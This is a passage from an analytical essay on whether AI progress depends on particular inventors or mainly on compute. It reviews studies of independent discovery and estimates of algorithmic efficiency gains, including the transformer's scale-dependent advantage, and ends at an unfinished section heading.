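A list of famous multiples cannot show how common multiples are, because it leaves out all other discoveries. Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from a whole field instead. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics, and 63% said that somebody had anticipated their work at least once. But Clancy estimates from the same survey that the risk for a single project was only about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly every protein model in a shared database before publication, Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that about 2.9% of proteins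 had more than one independent discoverer. The rate for patents is far lower. Between 1998 and 2014, American patent officials decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, while millions of patent applications succeeded.

Clancy uses these rates to estimate how likely an idea is to go unpublished if a researcher drops it. If there is a constant 2 to 3% chance each year that someone else publishes it, the chance that nobody does within twenty years is 54 to 67%. Most papers and patents may therefore have no replacement for decades.

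But most papers and patents don't matter much, and important problems attract more researchers. In Hill and Stein's data, the most popular group of proteins drew almost fifty times as many submissions as the typical group. Clancy supposes, for illustration, that an important idea has a 10% chance each year of finding another discoverer. The chance that nobody else finds it in twenty years then falls to 12%.

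Even so, a rate of 10% a year would be far too low for the compute-driven view, because a replacement would take between six and seven years to become more likely than not. The rate would have to be 50% for an even chance within one year, and 75% for an even chance within six months. Such rates are plausible when dozens of well-funded teams are chasing the same result, and they would have to hold for each discovery on which the timing of advanced AI depends.

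Clancy thinks the fragile discoveries are those whose importance people recognise only afterwards, since few look for them beforehand. X-rays and penicillin, which Simonton (2004), in *Creativity in Science*, includes among his examples of accidental discovery, were important long before anyone could have organised a race to find them. The same book recounts an experiment that Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, ran over lunch. He told eight colleagues that he had data which followed one kind of curve for small values and another for large ones, and asked for a smooth function to fit both. Within minutes, five of them produced the formula for black-body radiation that earned Max Planck a Nobel Prize. Simon took this as evidence that discovery is ordinary problem-solving. He may be right, but he had already chosen the problem, supplied clean data and told them to look for a smooth function, so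 the experiment doesn't show whether his colleagues could have replaced Planck at any step before the last.

### When a second discoverer limits the delay

Multiples suggest that inventors are replaceable, and they can also show how long a replacement would have taken at most. If a second person independently makes the same discovery a month after the first, then without the first person the discovery would have come at most a month later.

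A short gap between two people's discoveries is evidence that the first person was replaceable only if the second worked independently. If the second had read the first's results, or had merely heard that the thing could be done and tried harder as a result, then without the first they might have taken ten years or given up, even if they actually finished only a month later. Both people may also have depended on someone earlier. If two students of the same teacher make the same discovery a week apart, that is good evidence that either student was replaceable, but it isn't evidence about whether the teacher was.

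The maximum delay from losing an inventor also depends on what counts as the discovery. Whittle ran his engine a month after von Ohain, so if they worked independently, as Barnett and colleagues believe, von Ohain's absence would have delayed the first running jet engine by a month at most. But von Ohain's engine first powered an aircraft in August 1939 and Whittle's did so in May 1941, so the limit for jet flight is 21 months. Even if these limits are sound, they cover only the loss of von Ohain. If some event had removed both men, Whittle's dates would no longer limit the delay.

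AI researchers read one another's papers within days and often change employers, so it is hard to show that two of them made a discovery independently. Wars allow a better test because they cut scientists off from each other. Clancy reports that Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found that after the First World War broke out, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers also grew less alike every year until the war ended, so the two sides were increasingly working on different things. If existing knowledge determined what was discovered next, they should have kept making the same discoveries.

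The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stumped by a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might have known the answer. When contact resumed, he asked a Soviet colleague and found that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Clancy notes, however, that the total number of papers and citations in mathematics changed little after the Soviet Union collapsed. Perhaps the most important results had crossed the border anyway, or perhaps mathematicians on both sides had found them. Clancy guesses that the most important ideas would develop in much the same way without any particular scientist, but that less central ones would not.

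### A few people and a few moments

Another objection is that some people and moments have far more influence than others. A few scientists do most of the important work, and a few decisions set the course of events for decades. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Protocol required Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, to report an attack, but he correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not report one. Another officer might have followed protocol. If history contains many such moments, small differences at each of them should add up, and two histories that began almost alike would diverge instead of reaching the same outcome.

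The same invention can also have different effects in different places. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but making type for thousands of characters was laborious, and movable type changed Europe far more than it had changed China.

Barnett and colleagues could reply that a few people can do most of the work and still be replaceable, provided that others are close behind. Isaac Newton contributed more to mathematics than almost anyone, yet Gottfried Leibniz developed calculus independently. Part of Merton's evidence came from the many multiples that involved undoubted geniuses. Two distant societies both invented movable type. Petrov's decision about whether to act on a warning did not concern an invention, but a nuclear war would surely have delayed a great many inventions, so Barnett and colleagues would have to add that their claim assumes a civilisation that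 survives.

This seems to me a good answer when the person solved a problem that others were already working on, but a weaker one when the person got others to work on the problem in the first place. Andrei Kolmogorov began developing important results in probability in the 1930s, and over four decades he drew some of the best young Soviet mathematicians to Moscow State University. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, whom Clancy quotes, observe that American mathematicians did far less in these fields than the size of their community would suggest. America had enough talented mathematicians, but nobody there had founded such a school.

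## How fast have algorithms improved?

80,000 Hours attributes a threefold yearly gain to better algorithms, which is a reasonable reading of the older measurements. But the error bars on published estimates run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of the evidence by a researcher who produced some of it. If the field lost a sevenfold gain such as the transformer's, making up for it without buying more chips would take about 20 years at the low rate and about four months at the high one.

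### From a lower loss to saved compute

The illustrative scaling law from the first section can be used to convert a lower loss into a compute-equivalent gain. Its smallest model has a loss of 2.5, which is 0.8 above the floor of 1.7. This error above the floor falls with the sixth root of compute, so it halves whenever compute grows 64-fold. Suppose a better method reaches a loss of 2.4, or 0.7 above the floor, with the same compute. The gain is the factor by which the old method's compute would have to grow to reach 2.4, which is (0.8/0.7)⁶, or about 2.2.

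If the same 0.1 drop in loss had been from 1.9 with the old method to 1.8 with the new one, the compute gain would have been 64-fold, because the error above the floor would have halved. Equal drops in loss can therefore correspond to very different compute gains.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the gain more generally. If the old method uses compute C and the new one matches its performance with C/f(C), the gain is f(C), which may vary with C. Most of the measurements below assume that f is constant across scales.

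Researchers often report a halving time, the number of months it takes for better methods to halve the compute needed for the same performance. If methods become g times more efficient each year, the halving time is 12 × log 2 / log g months, so a threefold gain each year means a halving about every seven and a half months.

### Matching AlexNet with less compute

AlexNet's success at recognising pictures in 2012 set off the present wave of interest in neural networks. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) asked how much compute later designs needed to do equally well. Their target was for the network's five best guesses to include the right label for 79.1% of the test pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They retrained a series of published designs from public code and counted the FLOP each one used to reach the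 target.

EfficientNet, a design from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, so the compute required halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law would have made the hardware about 11 times more efficient. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the training images than AlexNet and half the compute per pass. GoogLeNet, another design, needed 11 times fewer passes, but each took 2.6 times as much compute.

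The figure of 44 is sensitive to small choices in training. Hernandez and Brown made a minor change to how the training program reduced the size of its adjustments over time, and this often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its inventors had stopped there, the same calculation would have given a gain of 30.

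The comparison also depends on which older system is used. In machine translation, the transformer matched a system from three years earlier with 61 times less compute, and one from the previous year with 9 times less. Ho and colleagues put the transformer's gain in language modelling at a factor of 7.2. A claim that the transformer was worth a certain number of years of progress therefore means little without a stated baseline.

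OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, the company's summary of the study, compares compute to money before and after inflation, except that a unit of compute accomplished more in 2019 than in 2012. Hernandez and Brown estimated that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times as much effective compute in 2018 as in 2012, multiplying a 300,000-fold increase in physical compute by a 25-fold gain from algorithms. They thought 25 was probably an underestimate, but the forecaster Ajeya Cotra later used their image result, which suggested slower progress, in her forecast of advanced AI.

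### How the threshold changes the rate

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) shows how much the measured rate of progress depends on the level of performance that later methods must match. AlexNet's accuracy, the share of pictures for which the network's single best guess is right, was about 63%.

| Accuracy to match | Halving time (months) | Equivalent yearly gain |
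|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000 |

The last figure is so large because early methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to reach 88%. Similarly, in the example of a finite internet, no amount of compute could bring the loss below 1.75. If a new method reached 1.74 from the same text, its compute-equivalent gain over the old method would be infinite, even though the new method might be only slightly better.

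Ideas therefore look more important relative to compute as the threshold gets harder, because the early models could have reached an easy threshold with a bigger training run. Either side of the argument about inevitability could cite a row of the table that supports its view.

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing one threshold by fitting a formula to published vision models at the sizes their developers had trained. They estimated a halving time of about nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Even near AlexNet's accuracy, their halving time is about half of Hernandez and Brown's. Part of the difference may come from Hernandez and Brown's retraining of AlexNet. They believed their version began training from better initial settings than the original, which would have hidden some of the progress since 2012.

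### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues applied the same approach to language. They collected results for more than 400 models on three long-used text-prediction tests, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. Of these models, 231 had enough information to use. For each of those, they recorded the loss, the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the date of publication. They then fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year.

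Their central estimates show how to calculate a halving time from such a law. In the term for model size, the error falls with an exponent of 0.068 as parameters increase, and at a rate of 0.004 a year when they do not. Dividing the second number by the first gives about 0.06, so the effective number of parameters grows by about 6% a year. The corresponding numbers for data are 0.040 and 0.036, which give a rate of 0.9. The exponential of 0.9 is about 2.5, so one token reduces the error as much as 2.5 tokens did a year earlier. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, so the two gains multiply to a factor of about 2.6 a year, which halves the compute needed every 8.7 months.

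After refitting the law to many random resamples of the data, Ho and colleagues report a median halving time of 8.4 months for the compute needed to reach a given performance, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They tried around 90 versions of the model, and the ten that best predicted data left out of the fit gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval from 1.5 to 17.6. They also measured how much less compute later language models needed to match GPT-2, Megatron-LM and Gopher, and found halving times between 6 and 15 months. About eight months is a fair summary of their results, but the uncertainty is as important as the central estimate. Epoch AI has since recalculated the interval with updated data and now gives a yearly gain of 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

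Neither of the two yearly rates in the worked calculation is statistically distinguishable from zero. In resamples where the rate for parameters is high, the rate for data is low, and only the combination is reasonably stable. The evidence therefore shows roughly how fast language modelling became more efficient, but not whether the methods made better use of parameters or of text. It also doesn't show whether methods learned more from the same text or developers found better text.

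### The 22,000-fold gain and its dates

Ho and colleagues' best-known figure is a 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency from algorithms between 2014 and 2023. They start in 2014 because the earliest model in their data with known training compute was published that year. Gundlach and colleagues date the same figure to 2012 to 2023, the period covered by Ho and colleagues' full dataset.

The shorter period fits the estimated rate better. A halving every eight months is a 2.83-fold gain a year, and at that rate a 22,000-fold gain takes about 9.6 years. Eleven years would have given a gain of roughly 93,000-fold. Spreading the 22,000-fold gain over eleven years lowers the annual gain to about 2.5-fold. This error is small compared with the confidence interval, but it makes the two papers appear to disagree about the rate when they are using the same estimate.

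Ho and colleagues calculated the 22,000-fold gain by extending their halving time over the whole period. Nobody has observed a gain that large, and no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. They note that early researchers probably didn't train language models with enough compute for such a saving to appear. They also warn that the gain from a method may change with scale, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gains they can account for to two changes whose benefit depends on scale.

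### How much of the gain came from compute

Over the same period, physical compute for training grew about a millionfold. Combined with the 22,000-fold gain from algorithms, this increased effective compute about 22 billion times. Physical compute accounted for six of the roughly ten factors of ten, and algorithms for the rest.

That division works for effective compute, but each factor's share of the reduction in loss depends on which is counted first. Suppose a model's loss starts 0.8 above the floor, and that more compute and better methods would each halve this gap. If compute comes first, it removes 0.4 and the methods then remove 0.2. If the methods come first, the shares are reversed. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages each factor's share over the possible orders, which here credits each with 0.3.

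With this method, Ho and colleagues attribute 60 to 95% of the improvement to larger models and data sets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The algorithmic share shrank over time, from about 41% between an early recurrent network from 2012 and a 2016 LSTM to about 7% between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3. They think the most likely reason is that developers began to spend much more on compute, since they found no sign that methods were improving more slowly after the transformer. In vision, Erdil and Besiroglu put the algorithmic share at 25 to 70%, again with larger shares in earlier years.

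This is good evidence for the compute-driven view's claim about where the measured improvement came from, but weaker evidence about what would have happened without new methods. A Shapley value assumes that compute would have grown with the old methods too, but developers might have bought fewer chips without the transformer.

### Why newer estimates are higher

Tests of language models soon become too easy to tell the best ones apart, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. Their formula for a model's score on a test is

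score = σ(s × (c − d))

Here c is the model's capability, d is the test's difficulty, s is how sharply scores on that test rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit uses no dates or compute figures, so any trend in capability over time comes from the scores rather than from an assumption about progress.

Epoch AI reports that its main method gives a yearly improvement of about 6 times, ranging from 2 to 50 across families of models. A simpler regression gives 20 times, and direct comparison of models gives 10, with individual results from 2 to 400. The same researchers can therefore get estimates that differ by a factor of about three from the same evidence.

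In 2025, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, tracked how much compute it took to reach fixed levels of capability and got a median of 16. His overall guess was 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Also in 2025, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker used a statistical model to get 3, with an interval from 2 to 40.

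| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7 | 16 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition | 2.5 | 9 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.8 | 8 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Language models, mostly pre-training | 3 | 7.6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Language models, mostly pre-training | 6 | 4.6 |
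| Scher | Language models, mostly pre-training | 16 (median) | 3 |

Some of the variation comes from having too few comparable models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points would imply that algorithms improve 5¹²-fold, or 244 million-fold, a year. Epoch AI rightly treats this as an outlier, but any line drawn through a handful of models has the same problem to a lesser degree.

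Whitfill identified a deeper problem with the 2024 estimate. Ho and colleagues assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, but some laboratories clearly have better methods than others, and the quality of a laboratory's methods may be related to how much compute it uses. If laboratories with less compute compensate with better methods, large training runs will outperform small ones by less than they would if methods were equal. The fitted law will then underestimate the effect of compute and attribute gains from added compute to the passage of time, making algorithmic progress look faster than it was. If the laboratories with the most compute also have the best methods, the estimate of algorithmic progress will be too low.

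So the bias does not necessarily inflate the older figure, but it might inflate it a lot. Epoch AI reports that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower, which would make the halving time six years instead of eight months, and in its survey it calls this potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". However, Whitfill's later estimate with Snodin and Becker is no lower than the one he criticised, so his objection increases the uncertainty more than it changes the central estimate.

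Estimates also differ in what they cover. The 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The later ones include some of the gain from post-training, in which developers adjust the finished model, for example with reinforcement learning. Test scores can overstate progress if developers train for the tests. Epoch AI's best guess for all stages of training is a gain of about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though its author says he might give a different number on another day.

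*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three figures that seem to agree much better: the halving every 8 months, Anthropic head Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and an estimate of about threefold from the falling price of open models. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the first figure concerns training compute, the second is an executive's guess, and the third concerns prices.

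### Better algorithms or better data

Much of the algorithmic progress measured in these studies may come from better data. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and points out that even recent success with reinforcement learning relied partly on data, which first made models good enough to earn some reward. Developers once trained on lightly filtered web pages and now spend heavily on selecting text, generating synthetic examples and commissioning new ones.

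Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the effects of model design and data by comparing model designs from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 across older and newer collections of text. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest contains text from across the web that a trained classifier picked out as likely to improve a model. Better data explained most of the progress, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that the work on models mattered much less.

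Some evidence suggests that data plays a smaller role than this. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most historical web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the researchers who ran it claimed a tenfold gain for their own new collection. If data accounts for most of the gain, individual inventors matter less to the measured rate, because many laboratories can filter text at the same time. But the rate would then depend on more than compute, as with synthetic data.

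### Catching up and moving the frontier

Most of these estimates measure catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed for an existing capability falls. Frontier progress means reaching a capability that no system has had before. Either kind of progress can be faster than the other.

Catch-up can be faster because a follower can learn from the leader's model. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Counting only the small model's compute makes this look like a large algorithmic gain, but developers had to train the large model first. Distillation also cannot produce a model more capable than any already built. Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress, so distillation is probably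 not the whole explanation.

Progress at the frontier can be faster than the measured rate because the measurements start too late to include it. AlexNet did something no earlier system had done, and inventing it may have saved an enormous amount of compute compared with scaling up earlier systems. Hernandez and Brown leave out this saving because they count from AlexNet onwards. They suggest that simply enlarging DQN, an earlier game-playing program, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could have taken a thousand or more times as much compute as AlphaGo did. Nobody tried this, so the number is an illustration, but it is why they think new capabilities account for more algorithmic progress than the savings that followed.

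The distinction matters for the claim that laboratories are replaceable. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and no prospect of more could match the leader's present model in about 25 months if algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, and in about 10 months if it rose 16-fold each year. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute. Such cases suggest that a leader cannot keep its advantage for long. They are much weaker evidence of how long followers would have taken alone, because DeepSeek knew that a reasoning model was possible and may have learned from the outputs of existing models.

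On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, the capability of the best available model rises by about 0.55 units a year. In late 2025 the ten best models, including ones from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, lay within about 0.2 units of one another, which is four or five months of progress. If the leading developer had vanished then, its rivals could soon have matched its latest model. But the developers had not worked independently, so their closeness in 2025 doesn't show how far any of them would have got had the others never existed.

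### What a smooth rate can show

The same rate of improvement, such as a halving every eight months, can come from many small ideas or a few large ones. The difference matters for the compute-driven view, which gains much of its appeal from trends that continue whoever is working on them. A hundred ideas that each bring a 1.1-fold gain multiply to about 14,000-fold, and four ideas that each bring an 11-fold gain multiply to roughly the same total. If a field otherwise improves 2.83-fold a year, it makes up for losing one of the hundred ideas in about five weeks. Making up for the loss of one of the four takes more than two years, even if the remaining ideas still arrive on time.

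The studies cannot tell these histories apart. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too few models to estimate a separate one for each year, and they warn against inferring that innovation was steady. Ho and colleagues tested whether the rate changed after various dates. They found a pronounced speed-up after the start of 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, but not after the other dates. They had too little data to detect smaller changes. In the AlexNet comparison, GoogLeNet alone accounts for a 4.3-fold gain, almost two fifths of the total on a logarithmic scale, although its design combined several ideas.

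Averaging can also make progress look smoother than it was. Hernandez and Brown describe a benchmark of 1,892 optimisation problems on which commercial programs doubled in speed about every 13 months for 21 years. They attribute part of this regularity to the number and variety of the problems, since a breakthrough on a few of them barely moves the total. (The head of one of the software companies designed the benchmark, so he also had a reason to show fast progress.)

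A steady rate shows that the field kept finding improvements under the conditions of the time, which is some evidence that progress didn't depend on any single discovery. Those conditions included a rapid rise in effort. Private investment in AI start-ups grew from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and Hernandez and Brown think this growth was probably important for keeping up the pace. Researchers also tend to measure progress in areas where there has been some. Erdil and Besiroglu cite Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson's survey of textbooks and research papers, which found that around half of algorithm families had improved little or not at all.

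Ho and colleagues tested whether the trend survives without a major invention by refitting their law to non-transformer models. The central estimate of the halving time hardly changed, at 8.8 months, but the 95% interval ran from minus 30.6 to 34.8 months, and a negative halving time means that methods were getting worse. Some of these models also came out after 2017, when their designers could already learn from the transformer.

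## Do better algorithms come from more compute?

A handful of inventions could produce what looks like steady algorithmic progress if they save more compute in larger training runs, because developers have been using far more compute every year. Most estimates instead attribute the progress to the passing of time, as if a steady flow of inventions had reduced the compute needed for training each year. Gundlach and colleagues tested the first explanation in November 2025, in a paper they have since revised, by trying to rebuild the 22,000-fold gain in language modelling from its parts.

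### Removing one invention at a time

They began with ablations, experiments that remove one component to see what it contributed. In a small modern transformer, they replaced a component with an older counterpart and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. They tested the formula for each unit's response to its inputs, the way the network represents word order, the normalization that keeps its internal numbers in a steady range, and the rules for adjusting the parameters. Most of the modern versions reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

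The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate figures, including the one for replacing LSTMs with transformers, gives a prediction that a modern transformer would need 21.7 times less compute than an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9 times. Presumably some changes fix the same weakness, so the second helps less once the first is in place. Multiplying gains from separate papers will therefore probably overestimate total progress.

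Gundlach and colleagues took estimates for some other changes from the literature. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, gave a gain of about a factor of 2, better data up to 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives about 76, which is about 1/290 of 22,000. Either the larger figure was badly wrong, or most of the gain appears only in bigger models than those they had tested.

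### Why the transformer's advantage grows

To find out, they trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best results for each level of compute:

L = 1.9 + A/Cᵃ

The irreducible loss is 1.9, and the exponent a measures how quickly the remaining error falls as compute, C, grows. The exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.093 for the modern transformer, and 0.089 for a transformer with several components from around 2017. The two transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the later refinements help about equally at every size. The LSTM improves more slowly, so it falls further behind as compute grows.

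We can use the exponents to calculate how quickly the gain grows. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C raised to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. If the transformer gets ten times as much compute, the LSTM needs about 24 times as much to keep up, so the transformer's compute-equivalent gain grows about 2.4-fold. In the experiments, the gain was 7.9 when the loss was 3.4 above the floor and 29 when it was 2.5 above. Extending the curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a gain of about 77.

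The second change that matters more at scale corrected a rule that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. With 100 times as much compute, their rule makes the model about 29 times larger and the text only 3.5 times longer. Hoffmann's later scaling law, known as Chinchilla, implies that both should grow about tenfold. Researchers traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of their experiments. The error did little harm at first but more as training runs grew.

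Gundlach and colleagues combine these results for a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. They compare the gains on a logarithmic scale, where contributions that multiply can be added.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 | 2.55 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 0.57 | 16% |
| Changes treated as equally useful at any scale | 2.6 | 0.41 | 12% |
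| All together | about 3,360 | 3.53 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of the total. The reconstruction still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or an error in the exponents might explain the gap. Over eleven years, the reconstructed gain implies that methods became about 2.1 times more efficient each year, compared with 2.8 in the older estimate.

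Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) estimates how much of this would have happened without the growth in compute, using the first version of the paper, whose total was larger. With the actual growth in compute, the projected gain by 2025 was 21,400-fold. With training runs held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it was 155-fold, and nearly all of that came from the transformer.

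### Progress that depends on the baseline

Suppose a developer trains the same design, a transformer with mixture-of-experts, every year, using about four times as much compute as the year before, and nobody discovers anything new. The design's compute-equivalent gain over an LSTM still grows by about 63% a year, because the LSTM would use compute less efficiently at each larger size. It is equally correct to measure the design against an ordinary transformer, and that gain stays at 2 every year.

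A smooth trend in algorithmic progress can therefore continue for years after people have stopped finding better methods. The two factors in effective compute are also not independent, so if physical compute grew more slowly, the measured gain from algorithms would probably shrink too. *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, MIT FutureTech's summary of its own paper, suggests that growth in compute, rather than many incremental innovations, may drive apparent algorithmic progress.

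### A long extrapolation from small models

The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. The largest run used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the 6ND rule. Extending the curves from there to 2023 covers a factor of about 65,000 in compute.

Small errors in the exponents greatly change the result of such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25%, while keeping the losses they had measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The exact figure of 3,360 is therefore very uncertain, but the two scale-dependent changes remained the largest part of the gain across this range.

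The LSTM is another weak point. It had a single layer and lacked other researchers' later improvements to the design. The experimenters checked that two layers performed worse, and they tuned its learning rate as carefully as the transformer's. But researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs. If LSTMs had remained the standard, somebody would probably have found ways to make large ones work better, and the 352-fold gain would be smaller.

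The experiments also didn't vary the training data. Patel and Han varied it at 10¹⁹ FLOP in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, and attributed a 12-fold gain between 2019 and 2025 to better data and a 3.7-fold gain to better model designs. Their comparison starts after the transformer's invention, so the modest gain from model designs agrees with Gundlach's finding that later changes to the transformer added little. The larger gain from data suggests that not varying the data could account for much of the missing factor of 6.5.

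### A few discoveries with large effects

These results partly support the compute-driven view, because most of the gain would not have appeared without larger training runs. But they also make progress look fragile, because a single design change accounts for 72% of it. If developers had had only LSTMs and compute had still grown fourfold a year, they would have needed a little over four years to make up a factor of 352. The older estimate of the transformer's gain implies seventeen months.

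Forethought has a good reply on behalf of the compute-driven view. If a method's advantage grows with compute, the method becomes easier to notice as compute grows. Had nobody found the transformer by 2026, a well-built one might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 1,000, and even a badly built one by a factor of 100. Its inventors would need little skill to notice the advantage. The late discovery would also bring a larger immediate gain, so the field could quickly make up much of the lost progress.

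This argument works best if somebody is already trying designs of that kind at a large scale, because a 100-fold advantage is obvious only to someone who has built the system. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method could perform worse than its rivals in small experiments but better in large ones, so researchers might abandon it before seeing any benefit. More compute makes such discoveries more likely, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will try the right methods.

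### How much compute inventors used

If compute were the main thing inventors lacked, important methods should have required large experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Peter Barnett, 2025) checks this for 36 innovations used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments.

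About half of the innovations needed no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips. Nine used negligible compute, typically because they performed the same calculation more efficiently, so checking them didn't require a full training run. The experiments in the transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight older chips. The illustrative chip from the first section, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would have finished them in about 11 hours.

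The most valuable innovation in Gundlach's reconstruction took little compute to invent but vastly more to show its full value. That weakens the idea that compute produced it. It also means that many laboratories and universities could have run the same experiments, which makes its inventors easier to replace if others were thinking along similar lines.

But costs have been rising. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Compute per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trend continues, the typical innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ FLOP and about a thousand H100s. Far fewer groups could afford that, so if an inventor were missing, fewer people outside the large companies could take their place.

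Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so they understate the compute researchers used. But the researchers had little reason to limit their use and might have managed with less. Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable, although Gundlach's results suggest that one or two contributed far more than the rest. A compute limit that allowed half of the innovations might have blocked a tenth of the benefit or most of it, depending on which half.

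### Methods that help without more compute

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) asked how much progress could continue if the supply of compute stopped growing. They divided innovations into compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, they estimated gains of 20- to 50-fold from the transformer and 7- to 11-fold from mixture-of-experts, both compute-dependent. They estimated gains of about 1.7-fold each from two compute-independent methods, layer normalization and rotary embeddings (a way of encoding word order).

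They then tested several methods on two small versions of GPT-2. The table gives each method's compute-equivalent gain over the unmodified model. A figure below 1 means the method made training less compute-efficient.

| Method | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
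| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods simplify the attention mechanism. They hurt the smaller model and barely hurt the larger one, as one would expect if they help only at scale. FlashAttention mostly saves time by moving data around the chip more efficiently, so it adds little to a measure that counts operations. The other methods helped at both sizes, which supports Sanderson's conclusion that some progress could continue if compute were frozen. But their combined gain fell by about half when the model roughly doubled in size. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, but if the decline continued, these methods would help large models much less than the label "compute-independent" suggests.

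Sanderson and colleagues' main real-world case is DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that training it took 2.8 million chip-hours, whereas Meta used 30.8 million hours on better chips for the largest Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figure. If it is right, a clever laboratory can manage with a tenth of its rival's compute, but that is still a lot of compute. One of DeepSeek's main methods was mixture-of-experts, which Sanderson and colleagues class as compute-dependent.

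Gundlach's reconstruction treats mixture-of-experts as a constant twofold gain. Forethought cites two other papers that estimate the gain at 7-fold and 20-fold, and in both the gain grows with compute. If those estimates are right, the scale-dependent share of progress is larger than 88%.

### Compute and research effort as complements

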